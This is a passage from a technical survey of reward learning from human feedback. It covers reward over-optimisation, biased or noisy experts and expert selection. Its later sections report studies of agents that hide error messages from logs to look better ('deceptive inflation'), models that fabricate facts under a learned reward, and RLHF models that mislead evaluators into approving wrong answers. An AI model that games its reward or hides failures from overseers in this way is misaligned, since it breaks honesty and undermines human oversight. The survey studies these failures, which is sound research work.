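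Letting the reward depend on history does not resolve the last two rows. Suppose the courier's owner is indifferent between serving only Ana and serving only Ben, because the worse-off customer gets nothing either way. If we replace each option with a fair coin flip between that option and serving only Ben, the first flip gives each customer two deliveries on average, while the second still gives Ana none. The owner prefers the first, which violates independence. No utility over histories can produce these preferences, so no reward over histories can either.

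Whether this counts against rewards depends on whether independence is a reasonable demand. Bowling and colleagues establish what follows if a goal meets their conditions, but do not claim that every sensible goal does. Many goals that violate independence have a close substitute that meets the conditions. The owner might want Ana and Ben to receive equal numbers of parcels each week, rather than equal chances. A reward that depends on the week's deliveries can express this goal, because the number of parcels each person received is a property of a single history. An owner who values the coin toss itself would not accept the substitute, and could not convey the goal through clips either, because a clip of the robot serving Ana does not show whether a coin decided it.

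Another reply is to use a reward with several components instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proved that any set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some Markov reward of this kind, but did not provide an algorithm for checking whether a given number of components is enough. Reward queries would then have to cover each component separately, for example safety and speed, and also how the expert wants to combine them. Skalse and Abate note that algorithms for training policies on several rewards already exist, but that most reward-learning methods still fit a single Markov reward. They leave open how much return an agent loses when it approximates one of these goals with a single Markov reward.

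## Does a small error in the learned reward guarantee good behaviour?

A small error in the learned reward does not guarantee good behaviour. Even when a Markov reward can express the goal, the agent learns it from a limited number of answers, so the reward model always contains some error. Developers usually measure this error on the kind of behaviour the agent showed when it asked its questions, but training then moves the agent towards whatever behaviour the model scores highest, including behaviour the model scores too highly.

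Suppose 10% of a language model's responses to some prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a true reward of 0. The reward model is right about every response except one bad one, which has a probability of 0.001 and a learned reward of 10. The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

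| Responses sampled (N) | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 9.94 | 0.01 |

The overrated response seldom appears among 50 responses, but it almost always appears among 5,000, and the program then picks it. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for this pattern, in which true reward rises and then falls as the number of responses grows.

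Over many steps, a much smaller error can do the same damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward models that give a little reward to a stepping stone on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, but the agent can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. If the model gives the stepping stone a reward of 0.2 per step and the agent can stay there, then under that model staying earns twice as much per step as reaching the goal.

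### When a small error does limit regret

Let p(y) be the original policy's probability of response y, and π(y) the new policy's. Under the new policy, each error counts π(y)/p(y) times as much as before. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²),

where ε² is the mean squared error under the original policy and C, the coverage coefficient, is the average of π(y)/p(y) over the new policy's responses. In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. A policy that always responds well makes good responses ten times as common, so its C is 10. A policy that always gives the overrated response has a C of 1,000. The bound for it is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, exactly the error it encounters.

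If the agent maximises the learned reward, its regret is at most the learned reward's average error on the agent's own outcomes plus its average error on the best policy's outcomes. A small error therefore guarantees low regret when no policy the agent might choose has a large C. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.001 in the data, C cannot exceed 1,000. To guarantee regret below 0.1, ε² must then be at most 0.0000025, 40,000 times smaller than in the example. The guarantee is useless for long texts, because most possible responses have extremely small probabilities.

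Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any C from 16 up to the largest possible, every way of using a reward model has a regret of at least √(C · ε²)/4 in some case. C now describes the good policy the agent is trying to match. Because the error is squared, rare large errors matter most. For the policy that always responds well, √(C · ε²) would be 0.03 if the average error of 0.01 were spread evenly over all responses, but it is 1 when the whole error is on one response, which is the entire difference between a good response and a worthless one.

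A large error can also be harmless, for example if the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by 100. *STARC* (2023) therefore introduces distances that convert equivalent rewards to the same standard form before comparing them. These distances limit the worst-case regret for every pair of policies, whereas the earlier distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) covers only optimal policies. Computing such a distance requires the true reward, so it can't be used to check a reward learned from people, though it can test a learning method in simulation. An agent also doesn't need a reward that is accurate everywhere. IDRL found better policies even though its reward models were usually less accurate overall.

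### Staying close to the original policy

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy p, usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over responses y from the new policy π. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(learned reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this exponential strongly favours the overrated response. The share of good responses never exceeds about 14% for any β, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the overrated response also prevents most of the improvement.

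Huang, Block and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which is (C − 1)/2. A response's probability then rises linearly, rather than exponentially, with how far its learned reward exceeds a threshold. At the strength they recommend on theoretical grounds, √(ε²/C) = 0.1, the agent in the example responds well 90% of the time and gives the overrated response 10%. They proved that the regret is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), where C depends only on the good policy and no longer on the worst policy the agent might choose.

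Best-of-N did slightly better in the example, at 95%, but only with a well-chosen N, which is hard to find without the true reward. In an experiment on school mathematics problems with 8,192 responses per problem, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models reduced a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method, at its best setting, raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, the methods did about equally well.

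A KL penalty fails most severely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not very rare. Suppose the learned reward is too high by more than t with probability 1/t². A policy can raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. This raises its average learned reward by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach any learned reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. The scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty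 alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards works in practice.

Stopping early is another way to limit the change. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule that provably prevents a fall in true reward. The designer must supply an upper bound on the angle between the true and learned rewards, treated as vectors. If that bound is too low, the rule may give no protection.

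### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured the effect systematically. A large "gold" reward model played the expert and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against them, and tracked the gold reward. It rose and then fell, following

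- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted numbers. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times did not. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also showed that the gold reward would never fall if the errors were independent and normally distributed, so the errors must have had some other form.

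*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

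√(min(log M, K)).

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, so ten times as many comparisons allow only about 2.3 more units. The gains also grow slowly with the number of answers. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the experiments, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. The theory also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated and assumes that the agent chooses its comparisons before seeing any answers. An agent might do better if it adapts its questions to earlier answers, or if answers about one response also inform it about similar ones.

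Optimising a learned reward does not always make the true reward collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a KL penalty, using a gold reward that stood in for the true reward. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but the gold reward levelled off and fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

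Large changes in behaviour did not show up in this average. Models trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies on 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before. Models trained against another left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% to 21%. Questions with no answer were rare among the usual prompts, so fabricated answers to them had little effect on the average.

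### Features missing from the reward model

More answers of the same kind do not help if the reward model lacks a feature that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a content recommendation system. Its designers care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the reward includes only the first two. Limited resources keep the sum of the four squared values at or below 100.

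Suppose revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. Shifting resources to revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are 5. If the system continues, it ends with about 7.1 for each of the two rewarded features and 0 for the others, a total of 14.1. A reward model that omits diversity and well-being could still fit the expert's answers well if those two features hardly varied in the behaviour the expert saw.

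They proved that optimising any fixed reward that omits a feature eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if the omitted feature can fall far enough and if changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable.

One remedy in the paper is to hold the omitted features constant, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Another is to keep updating the reward so that it contains the features that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the rate of updates. The paper does not calculate how many answers this would take, but every update requires a person to judge which features now matter most.

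### What the remedies cost in answers

**Coverage.** The agent could ask about everything it might do. If it drew responses at random from the original policy in the first example, it would need about 3,000 ratings for a 95% chance of including the overrated response at least once. If the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of answers, a coverage coefficient of 1,000 requires 100 times as many answers as a coefficient of 10 for the same guarantee. Exploring first and then choosing the questions, as Kong and Yang's agent does, reduces the number of answers needed when answers about one situation are informative about others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, suggest comparing pairs whose feature differences were least covered by earlier questions. Many of the answers will still concern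 behaviour that no good policy would show.

**Fresh queries.** Finding an error takes fewer answers once the agent has started to exploit it. If a partly trained policy produces the overrated response 10% of the time, rating 29 of the policy's responses gives a 95% chance of including it at least once. But each round of queries reveals only the errors that the current policy exploits, so the agent may need many rounds.

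In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of 1,000 comparisons each, with a gold reward model as the expert. After the first round, strong optimisation pushed the gold reward below its starting level. After four rounds it stayed positive, even when each reward model used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, so the benefit did not come only from having more data. Pooling all 4,000 comparisons worked best. Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting from the original policy in each round was most reliable, because policies that had already over-optimised rarely recovered.

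The expert can also check responses during training without retraining the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the learned reward of randomly chosen responses with the gold reward, minus a fine if the learned reward had been much too high. With the average fine held constant, checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points. Rare checks with severe fines were barely better than no checks. A standard run in their study produces 307,200 responses, so checking 20% means about 61,000 checks and checking 2% means about 6,000. An automatic expert may be able to do that many, but a person rarely could.

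A pessimistic agent subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each learned reward before choosing a policy. Suppose it estimates the reward of one response at 0.9 ± 0.05 and that of another, which the expert has hardly judged, at 1.2 ± 1. Subtracting twice the uncertainty gives 0.8 and −0.8, so it chooses the first. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which choosing the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the agent has. The pessimistic agent's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

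This requires no extra questions, but the guarantee depends on the questions already asked. For a reward with d features, the number of comparisons needed for a regret of r grows as

d · Λ² / r²,

where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. There is also a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as in other Bradley–Terry bounds. Only the best policy needs good coverage, so pessimism can take far fewer answers than covering everything. If the comparisons contain nothing like the best policy, Λ is large and the agent settles for familiar behaviour, even if the expert would have preferred something new.

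## What if the expert's answers are wrong?

An agent can correct an expert's random mistakes by repeating its questions, but if the expert consistently makes the same mistake, repetition only makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. The agent then needs other information about how the expert errs, because the answers alone may show no sign of a problem.

### Random mistakes

Suppose an expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 1/2 + Δ, independently each time. If the agent asks T times and takes the majority answer, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

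exp(−2TΔ²).

The bound guarantees that this is below 1% if T is at least ln(100)/(2Δ²), which is 26 answers at a margin of 0.3 and 231 at a margin of 0.1. An exact calculation shows that 13 and about 130 answers are enough.

An agent with many questions needs more answers to each one. With a margin of 0.3 and 200 questions, the bound requires 56 answers per question for a 99% chance of getting all of them right. That is 11,200 answers, or more than 12 hours of work at four seconds each. A reward model avoids most of this repetition because it pools answers to similar questions. Pooling also helps because answers to a repeated question may not be independent, since a person may remember their previous answer and repeat it.

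Asking several experts can correct mistakes that asking one expert repeatedly cannot. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of being wrong about a question and always gives the same answer to it. Asking one expert a hundred times leaves a 30% chance of error, but asking 58 experts once each reduces it to 1% if their mistakes are independent.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites language-model studies in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If every question has one right answer and two people err independently at the same rate, each is right about 75% to 87% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because disagreement does not reveal mistakes that everyone makes, and some disagreements may come from different preferences rather than errors.

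### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose an expert compares two actions, a and b, in one of two possible worlds.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | a | b |
| Expert prefers the better action | 60% of the time | 40% of the time |
| Expert prefers a | 60% of the time | 60% of the time |

The answers have the same distribution in both worlds, so even a million of them give no evidence about which world the agent is in. Most of them will almost certainly favour a, which is correct in the first world and wrong in the second.

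No other way of using the answers does better in the worst case. The answers look the same in both worlds, so the agent chooses a with the same probability q in each. It chooses wrongly with probability 1 − q in the first and q in the second, and at least one of these is 50% or more. If the better action is worth 1 more than the other, the worst-case regret is at least 0.5 for any number of answers.

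An agent that considers the second world unlikely can still choose sensibly, but that belief can't come from the answers. Kong and Yang exclude the second world by defining the correct answer as the one the expert gives more often than not. The Bradley–Terry model also excludes it, because in that model the expert usually picks the better option. If the agent knew that the expert was right only 40% of the time on this question, it could reverse the majority answer and learn as much as it would from an expert who was right 60% of the time.

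### Does it help to know which answers are unreliable?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to calculate how many answers it takes to overcome biased feedback. A fraction α of cases are hard, and the two worlds differ only in the rewards for these cases. On a hard case, the expert favours the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. On all other cases the answers are coin flips. Let γ be the regret from following the policy that suits the other world. Gaikwad's lower bound is that after n queries, the regret in at least one of the worlds is at least

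(γ/4) · exp(−n · α · κ),

where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small. Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the hard cases, and states that the agent can reduce its regret to η with at most

ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

queries.

With two actions and ε = 0.1, this definition, read literally, gives the two worlds in the table. The expert prefers action a 60% of the time in both, so the answers do not differ, but the calculation of κ assumes they do. The lower bound is still true but much too weak, because the worst-case regret is at least γ/2 for every n and does not shrink as n grows.

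The claim about the oracle does not hold under this reading. The agent learns from a flag which answers are unreliable, but not whether to reverse them, and the flagged answers are still the same in both worlds.

The proof of that claim uses a different assumption, namely that the average answer is 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other. In the example, the expert would prefer a to b 60% of the time when a is better and 40% of the time when b is better, and so would be right 60% of the time in both worlds. The mistakes would then be random, so a majority vote on the hard cases would correct them.

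Even under this second reading, the two bounds do not show that a flag reduces the number of queries. Suppose 5% of cases are hard, ε is 0.1 and the agent's target regret is a tenth of γ. The lower bound without a flag is about 230 queries, and the upper bound with a flag is about 2,300. Both grow as 1/(αε²). But the upper bound counts every case the agent draws, and only about 115 of these are flagged. If the agent can skip the others without using a query, the expert answers only about 115 questions. A flag can save the expert from questions whose answers contain no information, but it cannot correct a bias of unknown direction.

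The agent needs some verified answers to correct the bias. If the expert errs in the same direction on all flagged cases, the agent can identify that direction with 99% confidence at ε = 0.1 by comparing the expert's answers with the truth on 231 of those cases. It can then reverse the expert's answers on the remaining flagged cases. Gaikwad recommends estimating the size of the bias from separately checked comparisons, which would also reveal its direction. Gaikwad also suggests flagging cases on which two reward models disagree, but this would miss a consistent mistake that both models had learned. The paper describes simulations for testing the bounds but reports no results from them.

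### Separating preferences from irrationality

The two worlds are a small example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. More observations don't help, because the result holds even if the learning agent can already predict the behaviour perfectly. Answering a question is also behaviour, so the argument applies to reward queries.

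For example, if a person always chooses the apple over the corn, at least three explanations fit:

- The person prefers apples and chooses what they prefer.
- The person prefers corn and chooses the opposite of what they prefer.
- The person has no preference and chooses apples out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second and third explanations, although both seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates both the reward and the planner. Turning the first explanation into the second only requires reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match, which adds very little to the program.

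A realistic explanation of human behaviour is probably more complicated than any of these. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last step informally and don't prove it, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language.

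To escape the problem, an agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation alone. These are assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Kong and Yang's definition of a correct answer is one example, and a decision to trust certain verified answers is another. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that they share such assumptions. The result therefore does not show that learning from human answers is hopeless, but it leaves open whether a short list of assumptions would cover real human biases.

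An agent can at least detect some biases. For example, it could ask a person the same question several times, each time after showing them a different irrelevant number. If the ratings change with the number, some of them must be wrong, but the agent still needs an assumption to decide which.

### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Every assumption about how people answer is only approximately true. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour, so they ask whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the learned reward.

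Random mistakes can cause a lasting error if the agent models them incorrectly. Suppose a courier robot's expert values an on-time delivery at 10, a late one at 3 and a lost parcel at 0. The expert answers according to the Bradley–Terry model but accidentally flips 10% of the answers. The robot's model omits these flips. The robot can ask the expert to compare each kind of delivery with a lost parcel any number of times, and it infers the rewards from how often each option wins.

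| | True reward | Wins against a lost parcel | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | 90% | 2.2 |
| Late | 3 | 86% | 1.8 |

The flips keep every share below 90%, so the robot underestimates large differences far more than small ones. If a short cut gives it an even chance of arriving on time or losing the parcel, and the slow route guarantees a late delivery, the short cut is worth 5 and the slow route 3. But the robot values them at 1.1 and 1.8, so it takes the slow route. It would make this mistake even with unlimited answers.

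The robot could discover the problem by asking the expert to compare on-time and late deliveries directly. Its learned rewards for the two differ by only 0.4, but the expert's answers would imply a difference of 2.2. The robot could then add an error rate to its model of the expert.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same issue for rewards learned from demonstrations. They first showed that, for any environment with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, an expert can behave almost exactly as the agent assumes and still lead it to a badly wrong reward. The expert they constructed departs from the agent's model only at the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

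Their second result is more optimistic. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (divergence between the true and assumed behaviour),

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Reducing the error in the model of the expert therefore reduces the bound in proportion. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. It is stronger than it sounds, though. The courier's expert violates it, because the 10% of flipped answers put a floor under the probability of choosing the worse option.

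Hong and colleagues tested how errors in an agent's model of the expert's behaviour affect the reward it learns. They used small grid environments and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated experts were short-sighted, had a false idea of how their actions affected the environment, or had not finished learning the task. Small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward. Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, but the learned reward again improved as the agent's model of their behaviour became more accurate.

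These tests are encouraging, but each had only one unknown number to learn, such as the position of the landing pad. When a reward has many unknown numbers, there are more ways to mistake a bias for a preference. Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the reward rather than the regret of a policy, because in some environments a small error in the reward can lead to large regret.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away for them to consider. An agent that knows the person is short-sighted learns nothing about the distant reward from this choice, but an agent that assumes they plan ahead concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

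### Experiments with simulated mistakes

The B-Pref benchmark measures how much worse an agent performs when a simulated expert makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms worked fairly well when the expert always answered correctly, and when it declared ties or skipped some questions. They often did badly when the expert gave the wrong answer 10% of the time or chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model. On a four-legged robot, an expert that declared ties or skipped questions was more useful than one that always named the better clip.

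Asking each question three times and taking the majority would reduce a 10% error rate to 2.8%. But with a fixed number of answers, the agent could ask only a third as many different questions.

Lee and colleagues instead tried label smoothing, which treats every answer as 95% certain rather than certain. This made little difference, possibly because smoothing pushes the reward model in the wrong direction. If the correct option should win 95% of the time, flipping 10% of the answers reduces this to 86%, and smoothing reduces it further to 82%. Christiano and colleagues instead built the chance of a random answer into the model's predictions, which lets the agent recover the original 95% if the assumed error rate is right.

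Mistakes that depend on the behaviour shown are harder to handle than randomly flipped answers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulated several kinds of expert, with overall error rates from 10% to 40%. Some made more mistakes when two clips looked similar. For others, the chance of a mistake depended on how forcefully the robot moved its joints, on the assumption that jerky movements are hard to judge. The paper also used language models as the expert and found that their mistakes resembled these patterns more than random flips.

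They tested RIME, an algorithm that tries to filter out wrong answers. In most settings, algorithms without such a filter did better. A filter can recognise an isolated mistake because it conflicts with the other answers, but if an expert consistently misjudges some type of movement, the mistakes are consistent with one another. The reward model then learns them as if they were preferences, and the filter may even remove correct answers. However, on one two-legged robot, RIME handled mistakes linked to joint forces better than random ones, and its advantage grew with the error rate.

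### Choosing which expert to ask

If several experts are available, the agent can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Freedman and colleagues model each expert by a price and a reliability β, which multiplies the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. An expert answers at random if β = 0 and almost never errs if β is very large. All the experts have the same preferences, which the agent doesn't know. At each step, the agent either acts, without seeing its reward, or pays an expert to compare two items.

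The main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. The second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the second conference would be better, with an average of 5.2 compared to 5.0. The system therefore has to learn how much more the student values application papers than benchmark papers.

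Freedman and colleagues consider three professors with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. They suggest sometimes asking the second, because an expert who almost never errs reveals little about how much better one option is than another.

With these numbers, however, the second professor is far too unreliable to settle the question. They would prefer application papers 50.75% of the time if those papers are worth 8 and 50.25% of the time if they are worth 6. Telling these cases apart with 99% confidence takes more than 200,000 answers, but each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps. With a reliability of 1, the shares would be 95% and 73%, and about 50 answers would be enough. The most informative expert therefore makes some mistakes on questions this difficult, but not too many.

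Freedman and colleagues use a tree search to plan the system's questions and recommendations together. Over 20 versions of the problem, this earned more than exploring for a fixed time and then committing to one conference. But that comparison gave the tree search an advantage, because the fixed-time methods could ask only the second professor. A fairer test used the same tree search and compared letting the system choose a professor with assigning one at random. The system earned more when it chose the professor itself. With random assignment, it recommended all three conferences about equally often and usually failed to identify the best one.

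In a second example, the agent must find the best of several vaccines, and the experts are medical tests that differ in accuracy and price. An agent that never tested anyone earned slightly more during the trial because it avoided the cost of testing, but it did not learn which vaccine was best.

Other methods choose experts without planning so far ahead. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) selects queries by the expected value of the information in the answer. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets an expert's reliability vary by subject, so that a doctor might judge medical responses and a programmer might judge code. Its method learned more accurate rewards when it chose both the responses and the expert than when it chose only one of them or neither.

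An agent must also work out how reliable each expert is. A single expert's answers don't reveal this, because doubling the reliability and halving all the rewards leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. If two experts with the same preferences answer the same questions, the agent can work out which is more reliable and by how much. This comparison fails when experts share a mistake. If two of three experts make the same mistake, an agent that judges reliability by agreement will trust them over the third, who is right.

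Methods that concentrate on uncertain cases can also miss an expert's consistent mistakes. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent requests feedback after each episode only on the state-action pairs it is most uncertain about. This saves the crowd's time, but if the crowd consistently misjudges some behaviour, the agent soon becomes certain about it and stops requesting feedback. To find such mistakes, the agent would also have to check some of the cases it is already confident about with an expert who does not share the crowd's bias.

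## What if the expert cannot judge the behaviour, or is influenced by the agent?

If the expert cannot judge the behaviour, the agent learns to do what looks good to the expert. If the agent can also influence the expert, it may get more reward by changing the expert's answers than by behaving better. Here the expert's mistakes depend on the agent's behaviour, so training can make them more common, whereas a biased crowd makes the same mistakes whatever the agent does.

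### An expert who sees only part of the behaviour

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an expert who sees only a log of what the agent did. In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 to the expert. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also keep error messages out of the log. The expert dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r.

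Suppose r is 1 and the installation succeeds half the time. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, exactly as if the agent had stopped after installing it. If the expert considers both explanations equally likely, they value this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| Policy | True average return | Average return as the expert sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
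| Try CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent therefore learns to hide errors. To prevent this, the expert would have to be more than 5/(5 + r), or 83%, sure that such a log hides a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's policy looks better to the expert than the best policy does, and it makes the expert overestimate returns by more on average. The overestimate is 1.5 here, compared with zero under ordinary logging.

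The second failure is overjustification, in which the agent accepts a lower true return so that the expert underestimates that return less. Suppose the agent has installed Python and can now try to install NumPy. The attempt is equally likely to succeed, which is worth 5, or fail, which is worth −1. The ordinary log doesn't record a success. A detailed log does, but the expert dislikes reading the extra detail, which lowers the value of a success by 1. Trying the installation is therefore worth 2 on average with ordinary logging and 1.5 with detailed logging. A suspicious expert, who thinks a log with no NumPy entry has only a 10% chance of meaning success, values ordinary logging at −0.25, so the agent learns to write detailed logs. A trusting expert, who puts the chance at 90%, causes a worse result. Doing nothing also leaves no NumPy entry, so it looks worth 4.5, and the agent doesn't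 try to install NumPy at all.

Lang and colleagues proved that, if the state fully determines what the expert sees, at least one of these failures occurs whenever training on unlimited comparisons favours a worse policy over the best one. The expert's estimate equals the true return plus any overestimate minus any underestimate, so a worse policy can look better only if the overestimate is larger or the underestimate is smaller. The result also applies to methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

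An expert who knew the agent's exact policy and the environment, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average. They would know, for example, that an agent that always hides errors leaves a silent log only when it has failed. But the policy changes during training, and the expert's beliefs would have to change with it.

### When modelling the expert's beliefs helps

If the agent knows what the expert believes on seeing each log, it can sometimes recover the true returns. For example, the suspicious expert values the silent log at 0.5 more than Python alone and believes there is a 10% chance that the log means success. The agent can learn the value of Python alone from other logs, which have only one explanation. The value x that NumPy adds must then satisfy 0.1x = 0.5, so x is 5, which is correct.

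This does not work in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the expert's answers determine only an average of the returns for ordinary logging and for hiding errors. If the expert considers both equally likely, a return of 11 for each fits the answers, but so does a return of 1 for ordinary logging and 21 for hiding errors. An agent that learned the second pair would hide errors even with a perfect model of the expert.

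Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated expert. Standard training never found the best policy. Training that took the expert's beliefs into account found it in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because several return functions still fitted the expert's answers. They also proved that when only one return function fits, up to a constant, a small error in the model of the expert's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns.

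The remedy assumes that the designer knows these beliefs, which differ from person to person. People also don't assign a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what the expert expects about features that affect the reward. The designer could also use extra resources to let the expert observe everything on some queries. Another option is to let the expert question the agent about what happened, but this would require a way to get truthful reports from the agent.

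### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Even an expert who has all the relevant material may lack the time or skill to judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a language model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Each task used 250 questions with known answers.

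For the passages, Wen and colleagues trained one model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

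| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
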